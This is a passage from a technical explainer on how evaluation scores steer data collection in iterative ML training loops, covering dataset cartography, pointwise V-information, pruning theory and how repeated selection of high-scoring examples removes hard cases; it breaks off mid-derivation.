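# How evaluation scores steer data collection, and what happens to hard cases

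## How an evaluation score decides what data comes next

Developers once gathered all of a machine-learning model's training examples before training it. Many now work in rounds. They train a model, score its answers, use the scores to choose what data to generate, label or gather next, and train again on the result. Practitioners call this a closed loop or a data flywheel. New examples cost money, and scores are an inexpensive way to estimate which ones are worth paying for.

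A score here is a number given to one example. It may come from an answer key, the model's own confidence, or a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A selection rule, such as "keep the top 10%", determines which examples to keep based on their scores. The concern is that such a rule may steer collection away from hard cases, meaning examples that the current model seldom gets right. The next model would then train on fewer of them, though its average score might still rise.

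### One round, step by step

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, ran a loop in which a larger model, the teacher, wrote training data to make a small language model, the student, better at reasoning problems. In one of their four set-ups, the student was Mistral-7B-Instruct, the teacher was GPT-4o, and the starting pool held 7,473 school-level maths problems from the GSM8k dataset.

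Scoring comes first. The student answers every problem in the pool, and each answer gets a number for how unsure the student was while writing it:

score = −(1/n) × the sum of log p over the answer's n tokens

Here p is the probability that the student gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) just before writing it. If every token had probability 0.9, the score is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69. The formula doesn't require an answer key. Applying it to the pool with the current student produces 7,473 scores.

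The selection rule then selects the 1,000 problems with the highest uncertainty as the seed examples. The other 6,473 stay in the pool and may be selected later. The teacher rewrites none of them in this round, but some may appear in its prompts as worked examples, since each prompt for a new problem includes five question-and-answer pairs drawn from the whole pool.

To collect new data, the team prompted the teacher to write a somewhat harder version of each seed, with new names and quantities and one to three extra operations. The teacher then solved each new problem, and a filter removed any problem worded too much like an earlier one. The team assumed the teacher's solutions were correct because the teacher had 94.9% accuracy on GSM8k.

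The new question-and-answer pairs are added to those from all earlier rounds. The student is reset to its original weights, trained on the full set, and then used to score the pool again. After training on 10,000 pairs, it answered 80.6% of held-out test problems correctly. Across the four set-ups, picking seeds at random took 33% to 100% more data to match the best selection rule.

The choice of seeds matters a lot even though the teacher rewrites every one. Kessler and colleagues found that a rewritten problem's score had little to do with its seed's score, but the median score of a batch of seeds closely tracked the median of the batch the teacher made from them. A selection rule therefore has a good deal of control over the makeup of the dataset, though little over any one new example.

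### Scoring an example and scoring a model

Unlike an example score, a benchmark score is one number for a whole model, averaged over a fixed set of test questions. In the GSM8k loop, the team used example scores to pick the seeds. They used performance on 748 held-out problems to choose training settings, such as the learning rate, and to decide which saved copy of the student to keep. In other loops, the benchmark score directly affects which data comes next.

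In *MM-DataLoop*, Peng, Ju and colleagues (2026) used evaluation scores to revise the training data of a small model that reads images and text, repeating the process for 34 rounds. After each round, researchers and a language model reviewed five benchmark scores and the errors behind them, proposed a change to the training mixture, and trained again from the same base model. One change added 1,600 generated questions that required calculation from charts, and the score on a chart benchmark rose from 74.72 to 77.10. Over the whole search, the best five-benchmark average rose from 57.72 to 63.04.

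It is less clear that the steering caused this result. Peng and colleagues compared eight guided mixtures with two sets of eight random ones. The guided search found the best single mixture (62.95, against 62.64 and 62.73 for the best random ones), but both random sets had higher averages, and chance could explain all of these differences. Each training run yields only a handful of benchmark scores, and none of them identifies a particular example, so somebody has to guess what data would improve them.

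The guess can be entirely wrong about the cause. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a score drop that looked like lost ability. The model was still reaching the right answer, but a training fault had left it unable to stop writing afterwards, so the exact-match check rejected its output. More examples on the same topic would not have fixed the fault.

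Benchmarks also steer data collection when no single team is in charge. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the usual sequence: someone publishes a benchmark on which models do much worse than people, developers build training data that resembles it, and scores rise.

Some pipelines use both sorts of score, and the two can conflict. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chat model for Meta's social apps. The team used a reward model's scores of single replies to build training data, then tested each new version in week-long trials on real users. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, an unusually high win rate. In the live trial, however, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

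### Where the scores point

Selection rules steer in one of three directions: towards examples that score well, towards examples the model is unsure of, or towards failures.

The simplest approach to run is to favor examples that score high. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that operates computers through the screen. The model attempts tasks, and a check marks each attempt 1 or 0. Attempts marked 1 join the fine-tuning data. Those marked 0 go to an earlier, less selective training stage, so they are still used, but not as demonstrations of how to do the task. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) applies a similar rule to mathematical proofs. The model writes four shorter versions of each proof, a proof checker rejects the invalid ones, and the shortest valid version becomes the starting point for the next round. Nie and colleagues generate several replies to each user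 message and keep the best one if its reward passes a threshold. Otherwise, that message adds nothing to this part of the training set.

The GSM8k loop prioritizes uncertain examples. This approach comes from active learning, an older practice in which people label the examples a model is least sure about.

Collecting data where a model fails is the opposite of selecting high scorers. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that fixed datasets contain too many examples of patterns a model has already mastered and too few of rare or difficult ones. The developers sort their document-reading model's mistakes into a list of weaknesses, look for raw documents that match them, turn those documents into training data, and in later rounds shift the budget to the weaknesses that remain.

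No single direction of selection works best on every dataset. Kessler and colleagues also tried choosing only seeds that the student had answered wrongly. This did about as well as the best rule on three of their four datasets, but worse than random selection on GSM8k.

### What happens to the old data

Developers also have to decide what to do with the previous round's data. They can replace it, keep it and add the new data, or mix the two in a fixed proportion.

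The GSM8k loop adds each round's examples to the training set and keeps the earlier ones. If rounds are equal in size, the first makes up half of the set after two rounds and a tenth after ten. Nie and colleagues instead rebuild their reply set from recent traffic for every version. They also require that at least 10% of the conversations they select be opening exchanges and that no single chat character supply more than 3%. The 10% rule is a floor, meaning a minimum share that holds whatever the scores are.

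Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LoopTool*, mix by a schedule. They train a model to call software tools, with 18,304 examples in every round, and they change the recipe as they go:

| Source of the round's examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data not yet used | 100% | 31% | 15% | 8% |
| Past mismatches, with bad labels corrected | 0 | 10% | 18% | 20% |
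| New variants of those mismatches | 0 | 36% | 44% | 45% |
| Acceptable but unsure answers | 0 | 23% | 22% | 27% |

By round four, scores have had a hand in choosing 92% of the data.

Most of the theory on old data comes from work on model collapse, the loss of rare content and later of quality when models train repeatedly on model-generated data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives a small example of how adding new data while keeping the old can still go wrong. In a set of photos of health workers, 67% are labelled "nurse", and nothing visible separates doctors from nurses. A classifier that always outputs the likelier label will label every new photo "nurse". Adding as many of these newly labelled photos as there were originals raises the nurse share to 83%, even though all the original doctor photos remain. A model that instead outputs labels in proportion to their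 frequency keeps the share at 67%.

They also prove a limit on the drift. Suppose each round adds m examples with human labels and k with model labels, and let δ be the largest possible difference between a newly trained model's bias and the bias of its training data. If new inputs keep coming from the same distribution and δ does not grow with more data, total drift never exceeds δ × (m + k)/m. This limit is 2δ when human and model labels are equal in number, and 10δ when one label in ten is human.

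*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that test error kept growing when each round's data replaced the last, but levelled off when data accumulated. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the alarming results mostly assume full replacement, which they consider unrealistic for the large-scale first stage of training. They also point out that average error can hold steady while error on rare data gets worse. A stable average is therefore only weak evidence that performance on hard cases is holding up.

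### Coverage, pass rate and pass@k

In this literature, coverage can mean how much of the target range of inputs the data represent, for example across languages, document types and proof lengths. For problems with checkable answers, it can also mean the share that the model solves at least once. Narrowing is a fall in either kind of coverage from one round to the next.

The second sense depends on how many tries the model gets. A model's pass rate on a problem, p, is the share of its attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds:

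pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At k = 1 this is just the pass rate. As k grows, even a small pass rate turns into near-certain success, while a pass rate of zero stays at zero. Take four invented problems, before and after a round of training:

| | Pass rate before | Pass@32 before | Pass rate after | Pass@32 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem A | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 50% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
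| Problem C | 5% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Problem D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 36.3% | 70.2% | 47.5% | 50.0% |

The average pass rate rises by about eleven points, but average pass@32 drops by about twenty because the model no longer solves problem C. Someone measuring only single attempts would consider the round a success.

Real loops don't always behave like this. *OptProver* (2026) tracks a theorem-proving model over several rounds. The model's pass@1 and pass@32 rise together, with most of the gain in the first round and less in each round after that.

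The number of attempts also limits what a loop can collect. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL* (2025) describes rounds of about ten million proof searches over about three million problems, or roughly three searches per problem if spread evenly. If each search had a 5% chance of success, all three would fail 86% of the time.

### Four kinds of hard case

A low pass rate can have quite different causes, and it matters which one is at work.

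Some cases are hard because they are rare. Nie and colleagues' chat model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. It did so 75% of the time on a demanding test set, and 1.5% of the time after the team collected data aimed at the problem. Until the team corrected the reward model, it rewarded this mistake by giving higher scores to English replies to Hindi prompts.

Other cases are difficult no matter how many similar examples the data contains. *OptProver* attributes part of its slowing progress to long proofs, in which each step depends on many earlier ones and a single mistake invalidates the proof.

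A third group of cases is mislabelled, so the model's correct answers are marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues use a judge model to decide whether the prediction, the label, both or neither is at fault in each mismatch. Accuracy was 71.20% after round one. Round two raised it to 73.00% with this check but only to 71.30% without it, so bad labels cancelled nearly all of the round's gain.

Finally, some cases are unsolvable. No arithmetic on 1, 1, 1 and 1 makes 24, and no model can be trained to identify the doctor in a photo that lacks the clue. Zhang and colleagues discard a case when the judge finds both the label and the prediction wrong. This removes unsolvable cases, but also any difficult, solvable ones with a wrong label.

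A selection rule that uses only the result of 32 failures in 32 attempts cannot distinguish between mislabelled, unsolvable, rare and difficult examples. Some researchers sort examples into easy-to-learn, ambiguous and hard-to-learn regions, but this separates the four kinds only in part. Dropping all four usefully removes the mislabelled and unsolvable examples, but it also narrows the dataset by removing the rare and difficult ones.

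### Two ways for the average to rise

Suppose hard cases make up a share h of the examples, and the model's pass rate is a on ordinary cases and b on hard ones. The average is then

(1 − h) × a + h × b

If 20% of tasks are hard, and a model succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, its average success rate is 74%. Improving the model on either kind of task raises that average. But if the share of hard tasks falls to 5%, the same model averages 86%. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* gives a rising share of successful attempts as a sign that its loop works. Without other evidence, that rise could equally come from a better model or an easier mix of tasks.

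A fixed test set holds h still, which removes the easiest way to fool oneself, but a loop can still improve on one group of cases while getting worse on another. In the 34-round search by Peng and colleagues, a single benchmark rose by 18.43 points, which accounted for about 3.7 of the 5.3 points gained on average, while two others fell by around half a point each. An analysis of a single evaluation run shows a sharper split for one of the top mixtures, which had an average score of 62.95. Groups of questions that offered answer options gained 3.68 points on average over the untrained model, while groups that called for a free-form or numeric answer lost 2.14. These figures are not enough to determine whether the mixture had too few free-form examples or taught the model some habit that only helps with multiple choice.

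## What an example's score says about its difficulty

The uncertainty score in the GSM8k loop comes from one answer by one version of the student. A single poor score doesn't show whether the model is about to learn the problem or will never learn it. Tracking the model over a whole training run provides more evidence.

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a method that many later studies build on. The method needs a labelled dataset and a model that gives a probability to each possible label.

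### Drawing the map

Train the model on the whole dataset for several passes, called epochs. After each epoch, record the probability that the model gives to each example's "true" label, meaning the label in the dataset, whether or not it is correct. After E epochs, each example has E probabilities, p₁ to p_E, and two numbers describe them:

confidence: μ = (p₁ + … + p_E) / E

variability: σ = √( [(p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E )

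Confidence is the mean and variability the standard deviation. Here they are for three invented examples over five epochs:

| Probability of the true label, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.30, 0.80, 0.20, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.27 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

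The map plots variability from left to right and confidence from bottom to top. Easy examples are in the top left corner, hard ones in the bottom left, and ambiguous ones on the right. The rightmost examples always have middling confidence, because variability (σ) can't exceed √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is confidence. An example with a confidence of 0.95 can have a variability of at most 0.22, while one with a confidence of 0.5 can reach 0.5.

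Swayamdipta and colleagues defined the regions by ranking the examples rather than by fixed cutoffs, taking, say, the third of the dataset with the highest variability. "Ambiguous" therefore means ambiguous compared with the rest of that dataset, for that model.

### Training on one region at a time

To find out what each region contributes, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on a third of the data at a time. Their main test used WinoGrande, about 40,000 sentences with a blank and two candidate words to fill it, and RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. They measured accuracy on held-out WinoGrande sentences (in-distribution) and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a separately written set of similar puzzles (out-of-distribution):

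| Training data | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Lowest-confidence third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the examples came within a point of training on the full dataset on the in-distribution test and beat it by 1.6 points on the out-of-distribution test. Training on the examples the model scored best on gave worse results than training on random ones on both tests. The in-distribution gaps are large compared with the variation between the three runs behind each figure (0.2 to 1.3 points). The out-of-distribution gaps are smaller, so the 1.6-point lead deserves some caution.

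The good results from the low-confidence third of WinoGrande are a little misleading. Few examples fall in the hard region of the dataset's map, so that third must also include many from the ambiguous region.

An ambiguous subset can also be too small to train on. When the team kept only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, the model did no better than chance, even after several restarts, although training worked on random subsets of that size. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous subset with easy examples made training succeed, and the model then beat one trained on a random subset of equal size in-distribution. Replacing too many lowered accuracy again. Collecting only borderline cases can therefore make training fail completely because there are too few easy ones.

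Newer tests don't always favour ambiguous examples. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, repeated the exercise on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. They used both the original human-written sentences and sentences that language models had generated for the same task. "Correctness" in the table is the share of epochs in which the model's top choice was the true label:

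| Third of the data used | Accuracy, human-written | Accuracy, generated by Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 58.1% | 38.3% |
| Random | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| Highest confidence | 56.5% | 19.9% |
| Highest correctness | 59.3% | 42.4% |
| Most ambiguous | 51.6% | 38.9% |
| Lowest confidence | 33.2% | 37.6% |

On the human-written data, training on the ambiguous third gave worse results than training on a random third, and training on the examples that the model got right most often gave the best. The order was much the same on Yelp reviews, an out-of-distribution test. Many of SST-5's ambiguous examples may have doubtful labels because sentiment grades are partly a matter of taste, whereas people had checked WinoGrande's labels carefully. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results.

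Training on the highest-confidence third of the generated data gave 19.9% accuracy, about what a model would get by always choosing the same one of five grades. Examples from the same region of the map can evidently be useful in one dataset and useless in another.

The map also depends on the model used to make it. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that similar models produce maps of similar shape but may put the same example in different regions. Lago and colleagues compared four models and found that the positions of human-written examples shifted in no particular direction. Generated examples shifted more systematically, becoming easier for some models and harder for others. A list of hard cases made with one model is therefore only a rough guide for choosing another model's data.

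### Hard, or just mislabelled?

The hard-to-learn corner contains examples whose recorded label the model almost never predicts. One explanation is a difficult example. Another is a wrong label.

Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels and trained again to see where wrong labels end up. The flipped examples fell to low confidence, and a simple classifier using only confidence could separate them perfectly from the untouched ones. But this test was easy because the team had flipped labels on easy examples, where a wrong label conflicts with what the model has learned from other examples. Real labelling mistakes are probably more common on confusing examples.

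In the original data, the classifier flagged 31 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000. SNLI is a natural language inference dataset, where the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples and 76% of the flagged SNLI examples to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged examples.

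The flag is informative, but about a quarter of the flagged SNLI examples in the sample had nothing wrong with them. If the sample is typical, deleting everything flagged would remove about 3,600 sound examples that are hard for the model.

What happens when people delete them anyway? Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, removed low-confidence examples from three Russian datasets and retrained a BERT model on the rest. As a control, they removed equally many examples at random. The scores are macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 in which every class counts equally however few examples it has:

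| Task | Training examples | Nothing removed | Low-confidence removed | Random removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotions in forum posts | 49,123 | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
| Acceptable or unacceptable sentences | 8,524 | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 2,337 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.585 |

Low-confidence examples were less valuable than random ones, as one would expect if many had wrong labels. But removing them to get rid of bad labels never helped. On the acceptability task, 1,160 of the 1,234 removed examples came from the "unacceptable" class, which was already the smaller of the two.

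Shevchenko and Bruches also tried Confident Learning, which splits the data into parts (four here) and, for each part, trains a model on the others. It flags an example when the model trained without it gives another label a high enough probability. The threshold for each label is the average probability that the models give it on examples carrying that label. This method removed 35% of the smallest dataset and raised the score from 0.644 to 0.658, the only improvement in the study. With around 290 test examples, that is roughly four more correct answers. On the acceptability task it did more harm than the confidence rule, and again most of the examples it removed came from the smaller class.

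Asking many people gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, used a collection in which 100 people had labelled each inference example. Entropy measures how much they disagreed:

H = −Σ q × log q

The sum runs over the three labels, and q is the share of people who chose each one. H is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.33 for a 90–10 split between two labels, and 1.10 for an even three-way split. Examples with more disagreement had a higher average loss over training, so the model gave less probability to the majority label. The correlation was positive in all 25 set-ups, which covered six models, but it ranged from 0.06 to 0.43. Even in the set-up with the strongest correlation, human disagreement accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how hard the examples were to learn.

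Contested examples don't fit neatly into the rare, difficult, mislabelled or unsolvable categories. Checking won't find one right label for a sentence pair that splits people 50–50. Their loss also depends strongly on the training method. Steele compared ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Loss on contested examples rose during training under LoRA but fell under ordinary fine-tuning, while loss on most uncontested examples fell under both. Training on the full spread of the 100 votes instead of the majority label made no real difference, so unreliable majority labels are unlikely to be the cause of the rise.

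In any data collection loop that uses LoRA to save money, some examples will look unlearnable because of the training method, and a rule that drops unlearnable examples will drop them.

It is better to have someone check a low-scoring example than to delete it automatically. Relabelling a sample of these examples shows how many are mislabelled. Counting removals by class would have exposed the problem in the acceptability data before anyone retrained the model.

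### Difficulty in bits

A data map scores the same examples the model was trained on, so a large model can memorise a wrong label. This raises the model's confidence in that label in later epochs and makes the mistake harder to find.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) scores held-out examples instead. V is a family of models, such as all the models that fine-tuning BERT can produce. Usable information is what a model in that family can extract from an input. For instance, an encrypted film review still contains all its information about the reviewer's opinion, but BERT can use almost none of it.

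Their score for one example is pointwise V-information, or PVI. It takes two models. One trains normally on inputs and labels. The other trains on the same labels with every input left blank, so it learns only how common each label is. Then

PVI = log₂ p(true label, given the input) − log₂ p(true label, given a blank)

Suppose three labels are equally common. The blank-input model gives each a probability of 1/3, and −log₂(1/3) is 1.58 bits. If the normal model gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1.58 − 0.15 = 1.43 bits. If it gives the true label a probability of 0.05, the PVI is 1.58 − 4.32 = −2.74 bits. A negative value means seeing the input made the model's guess worse.

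Scores in bits can be compared across datasets with different numbers of labels. In all three datasets tested, BERT's predictions started to go wrong at around 0.5 bits. Scores from different models had correlations above 0.80 on SNLI, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, a set of sentences marked as grammatical or not. BERT can use less of the information in CoLA, which makes its scores noisier, so difficulty scores are least reliable on the datasets that are hardest for a model.

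PVI doesn't separate hard examples from mislabelled ones either. Among the CoLA test sentences, "Wash you!" has the lowest score, −4.6 bits, and is correctly labelled "ungrammatical". "Cynthia chewed." has the fifth-lowest, −3.5 bits, and the same label, but its label is probably wrong, because people do use "chew" without an object.

PVI and cartography mostly agree, since the three regions of a data map have clearly different ranges of PVI. The choice between them is largely practical. PVI needs two training runs and held-out data, while a map needs one run with the probabilities saved after each epoch. Only the map shows whether a middling score comes from a probability that stayed about the same across epochs or one that repeatedly rose and fell.

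### Collecting new data from the ambiguous region

The work described so far used scores only to sort existing data, but Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, used a data map to decide what new data to create. They started from MultiNLI, an inference dataset with 393,000 examples, and ran one round of a data-creation loop.

They first mapped MultiNLI with RoBERTa-large and took seeds from the most ambiguous 25%. For each seed, they found the four examples with the same label closest to it in the model's internal representation. These neighbours tend to share a pattern of reasoning more than a topic. For example, one seed paired a 5% chance that a part has no defects with a 95% chance that it has a defect.

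The team then put the seed and its neighbours into a prompt and had GPT-3 write five new examples of the same kind. For the seed about defects, GPT-3 wrote a pair of sentences about 1% of seats being vacant and 99% being occupied.

The team then filtered the new examples. Variability as defined above requires a true label, which these examples did not have yet, so the team ran each one through the saved copies of RoBERTa from every epoch, computed the standard deviation of each label's probability across those copies, and took the largest of the three. They kept the half with the highest values, in equal numbers for each intended label.

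Finally, two crowdworkers reviewed each of 118,724 examples. Each chose a label and could also revise the text or discard the example. The finished dataset holds 107,885 examples. The crowdworkers revised only 3.54% of these, so they mostly contributed labels.

A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WANLI alone beat one fine-tuned on MultiNLI on all eight out-of-distribution test sets, though WANLI is only about a quarter the size. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS, a test of misleading word overlap, and from 32.4% to 41.1% on Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool existing models. Adding MultiNLI to the training data lowered accuracy on seven of the eight.

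Nobody knows how much of this gain comes from starting with ambiguous seeds, because Liu and colleagues could not afford to build comparison datasets, such as one with random seeds. GPT-3's more varied sentences or the fresh human labels might explain much of the gain.

There is some evidence that the filter mattered more than the prompts. Lago and colleagues tried four prompts with more recent open models, including one that showed examples from each region and asked for ambiguous ones. The choice of prompt did not consistently affect where the generated examples landed on the map. A developer who wants ambiguous examples should score the generated examples, regardless of the prompt used.

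WANLI also narrowed for a reason unrelated to its selection rule. The seeds were balanced across the three labels, as were the intended labels of the examples that passed the filter, but after human labelling only 15% of the examples were contradictions. GPT-3 had trained mostly on text that makes sense from one sentence to the next, and it was bad at producing sentences that contradict each other.

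### A loop that marks hard cases down

*Hidden Cartographer* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the map to language models that write whole answers. It replaces the probability of one label with the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the correct answer, so that long answers aren't penalised.

Their loop selects which questions experts answer next. Experts first answer a small random sample. From these answers, the team computes confidence and variability, then trains a small predictor to estimate both from the language model's internal activity on the question alone. The predictor scores the unanswered questions, experts answer those with the highest scores, and the team retrains the predictor. After five such rounds, the team recomputes exact scores for all the answered questions and keeps the best half for the final training set.

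The score, with confidence C and variability V each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is

0.5 × C + 0.5 × V − 0.2 × (distance of C from its median + distance of V from its median)

Suppose the medians are 0.5 for C and 0.4 for V. An ambiguous example with C = 0.6 and V = 0.8 scores 0.60. An easy one with C = 0.95 and V = 0.1 scores 0.375. A hard one with both at 0.1 scores −0.04. The formula ranks hard examples well below almost all easy ones. If the low scorers are mostly mistakes, skipping them saves money. If they are cases of a rare disease or an unusual kind of contract, no one will ask an expert about them unless they happen to be in the first sample.

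The benchmark results are good. Llama 2 7B, an older model, averaged 51.5% accuracy after training on the 15% of the medical data that the method selected, against 48.6% for a random 15% and 53.1% for all of it. In finance the method scored 77.9% and random selection 74.6%. In law the scores were 44.7% and 35.4%, but nearly all of that gap came from one of three benchmarks. These averages don't show how the model did on the kinds of question to which the formula gives low scores.

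Most of the benefit seems to come from the exact scoring at the end. When Qin and colleagues had experts answer randomly chosen medical questions and applied only that scoring, accuracy was still 51.0%. A team worried about losing rare cases could collect at random and give up about half a point of accuracy.

### When easy examples are the better choice

A good rule sometimes chooses easy examples, as the SST-5 results suggest. Two theories explain when to expect this.

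Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied pruning, or discarding part of a dataset before training. They analysed a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary on the correct side, so examples with large margins are easy and those with small margins are hard. Keeping the hardest examples worked best when there were many examples per model parameter. When there were few, it was better to keep the easiest, and keeping the hardest was worse than choosing at random.

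Easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, and hard ones help to place it exactly. When there is little data, the rough position is still unknown, and a handful of borderline cases won't reveal it. The team saw the same switch, with hard examples becoming more useful than easy ones as data increased, in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos.

The theory also shows that the less accurate the difficulty score is, the more of the data one has to keep. In practice the margins come from a rough preliminary model, whose boundary is tilted away from the true one. If the tilt is 10 degrees, pruning the data to less than 24% of the examples has no benefit, even when data is abundant. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%.

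Sorscher and colleagues tested ten difficulty scores on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos. Using the best scores, they could remove about 20% of the images with almost no loss of accuracy, but most scores did worse. Removing images by any of the ten scores made the classes more imbalanced, which hurt accuracy until the team added a rule to keep the classes partly balanced. The lopsided deletions in the Russian acceptability data were therefore not unique to that dataset.

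Sorscher and colleagues' theory assumes correct labels. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) dropped that assumption in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*. Their set-up has a true boundary, a labeller with its own boundary, and a selector that rates examples by difficulty. The labeller's error rate is the angle between its boundary and the true one, divided by 180 degrees, so an 18-degree tilt gives 10% wrong labels.

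They proved that if the selector is near perfect and data is abundant, the best way to keep a given fraction of the data is to keep the hard examples when the labeller is near perfect and the easy ones when it is poor. Every wrong label lies in the wedge between the labeller's boundary and the true one, and most of that wedge is close to the true boundary, where the hard examples are. With a poor labeller, choosing hard examples therefore largely means choosing mislabelled ones.

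However, pruning doesn't always help. Dohmatob and colleagues compared keeping hard examples with keeping random ones in simulations with scarce or abundant data and a good or poor labeller. Using all the data gave the lowest error except when data was abundant and the labels were good, in which case discarding most of the data lowered the error.

The predicted switch appeared on ImageNet when researchers used a model to label images and then chose among them by difficulty. Keeping easy examples worked better when the labelling model had learned from 160,000 images, while keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. In a further test, a model trained repeatedly on its own labels. Its accuracy fell from round to round when it used every image, but held steady when it used only hard images whose labels had passed a check. The check is essential because hard images are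 otherwise the most likely to have wrong labels.

This suggests that the right selection rule for a data loop changes as the model improves, so a rule chosen in round one will probably be wrong by round ten. Early on, when the model is weak and labels its own data badly, easy examples are the safer choice. Later, choosing easy examples wastes money on examples the model already handles well.

Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain why a language model can do better on a mathematics test overall when trained on less data, but worse on the hardest questions. On AIME, an American competition, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.7% after training on 1,000 carefully chosen problems and 50.2% after training on 114,000. On only the hardest AIME questions, more data generally helped, with scores of 28.4% after 1,000 examples, 52.1% after 10,000 and 64.9% after a million. They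 argue that the model was already strong on most of the questions, so a few hard examples were enough to refine it, but it was weak on the hardest ones and still needed many more examples.

That is plausible, but the figures come from different research groups using different data. The 1,000 examples in the second series are not the curated 1,000 from the first, so these numbers don't show how the curated set did on the hardest questions.

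## What happens when high-scoring examples are repeatedly selected

Selecting high-scoring examples once may do little harm, and it can even help when labels are poor. Repeating the selection every round compounds its effect, so hard cases can disappear quickly.

### A pool with three groups

Suppose that 60% of the problems in a pool are easy, 30% are medium and 10% are hard, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. In each round the model attempts every problem once. The team keeps the solved problems, then refills the pool with new ones of the same kinds in the same proportions. For now, assume that training doesn't change the pass rates. Each group's share then follows a simple rule:

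new share = old share × pass rate / average pass rate

The average pass rate at the start is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70, so the hard group's share after one round is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.70, or 1.4%. Three rounds look like this:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average pass rate | Variance of pass rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.70 | 0.072 |
| After round 1 | 77.1% | 21.4% | 1.4% | 0.80 | 0.034 |
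| After round 2 | 86.5% | 13.3% | 0.18% | 0.85 | 0.019 |
| After round 3 | 92.1% | 7.9% | 0.02% | 0.87 | 0.012 |

Repeated selection reduces the number of hard problems in a pool of 10,000 from 1,000 to 143, then 18, then 2. The average pass rate rises by 17 points even though the model has learned nothing.

Each round multiplies the ratio of easy to hard problems by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which takes it from 6:1 to 4,374:1 in three rounds. The ratio of easy to medium problems grows only 1.8-fold per round, but the medium group still falls below 1% of the total after seven rounds. A group gains share only while its pass rate is above the average, and the average keeps rising. A small extra group with a pass rate of 0.8 would grow at first, then shrink once the average passed 0.8.

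This selection rule is fairly lenient, because it treats a solved hard problem the same as a solved easy one. If a team instead ranked problems by pass rate and kept the top 60%, it would lose both the medium and the hard group in one round.

### The same rule for any reward

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved that much the same happens when a generative model trains on a selection of its own outputs. One of their examples is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. Users pick one to enlarge, a dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and later models may train on them.

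In the mathematical version, the current generator produces K samples, someone picks one, and the next generator trains on the picks. The probability of picking a sample with reward r is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all K samples. With two samples, a reward of 2 beats a reward of 1 about 73% of the time. The theory also assumes that each new generator reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly.

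One round multiplies the probability density of a sample x by

H(x) = average of [ K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 rivals) ]

where the average is over rivals drawn from the same generator. When K is large, the bottom of the fraction is close to K times the generator's average of e^r, so the factor tends to

e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

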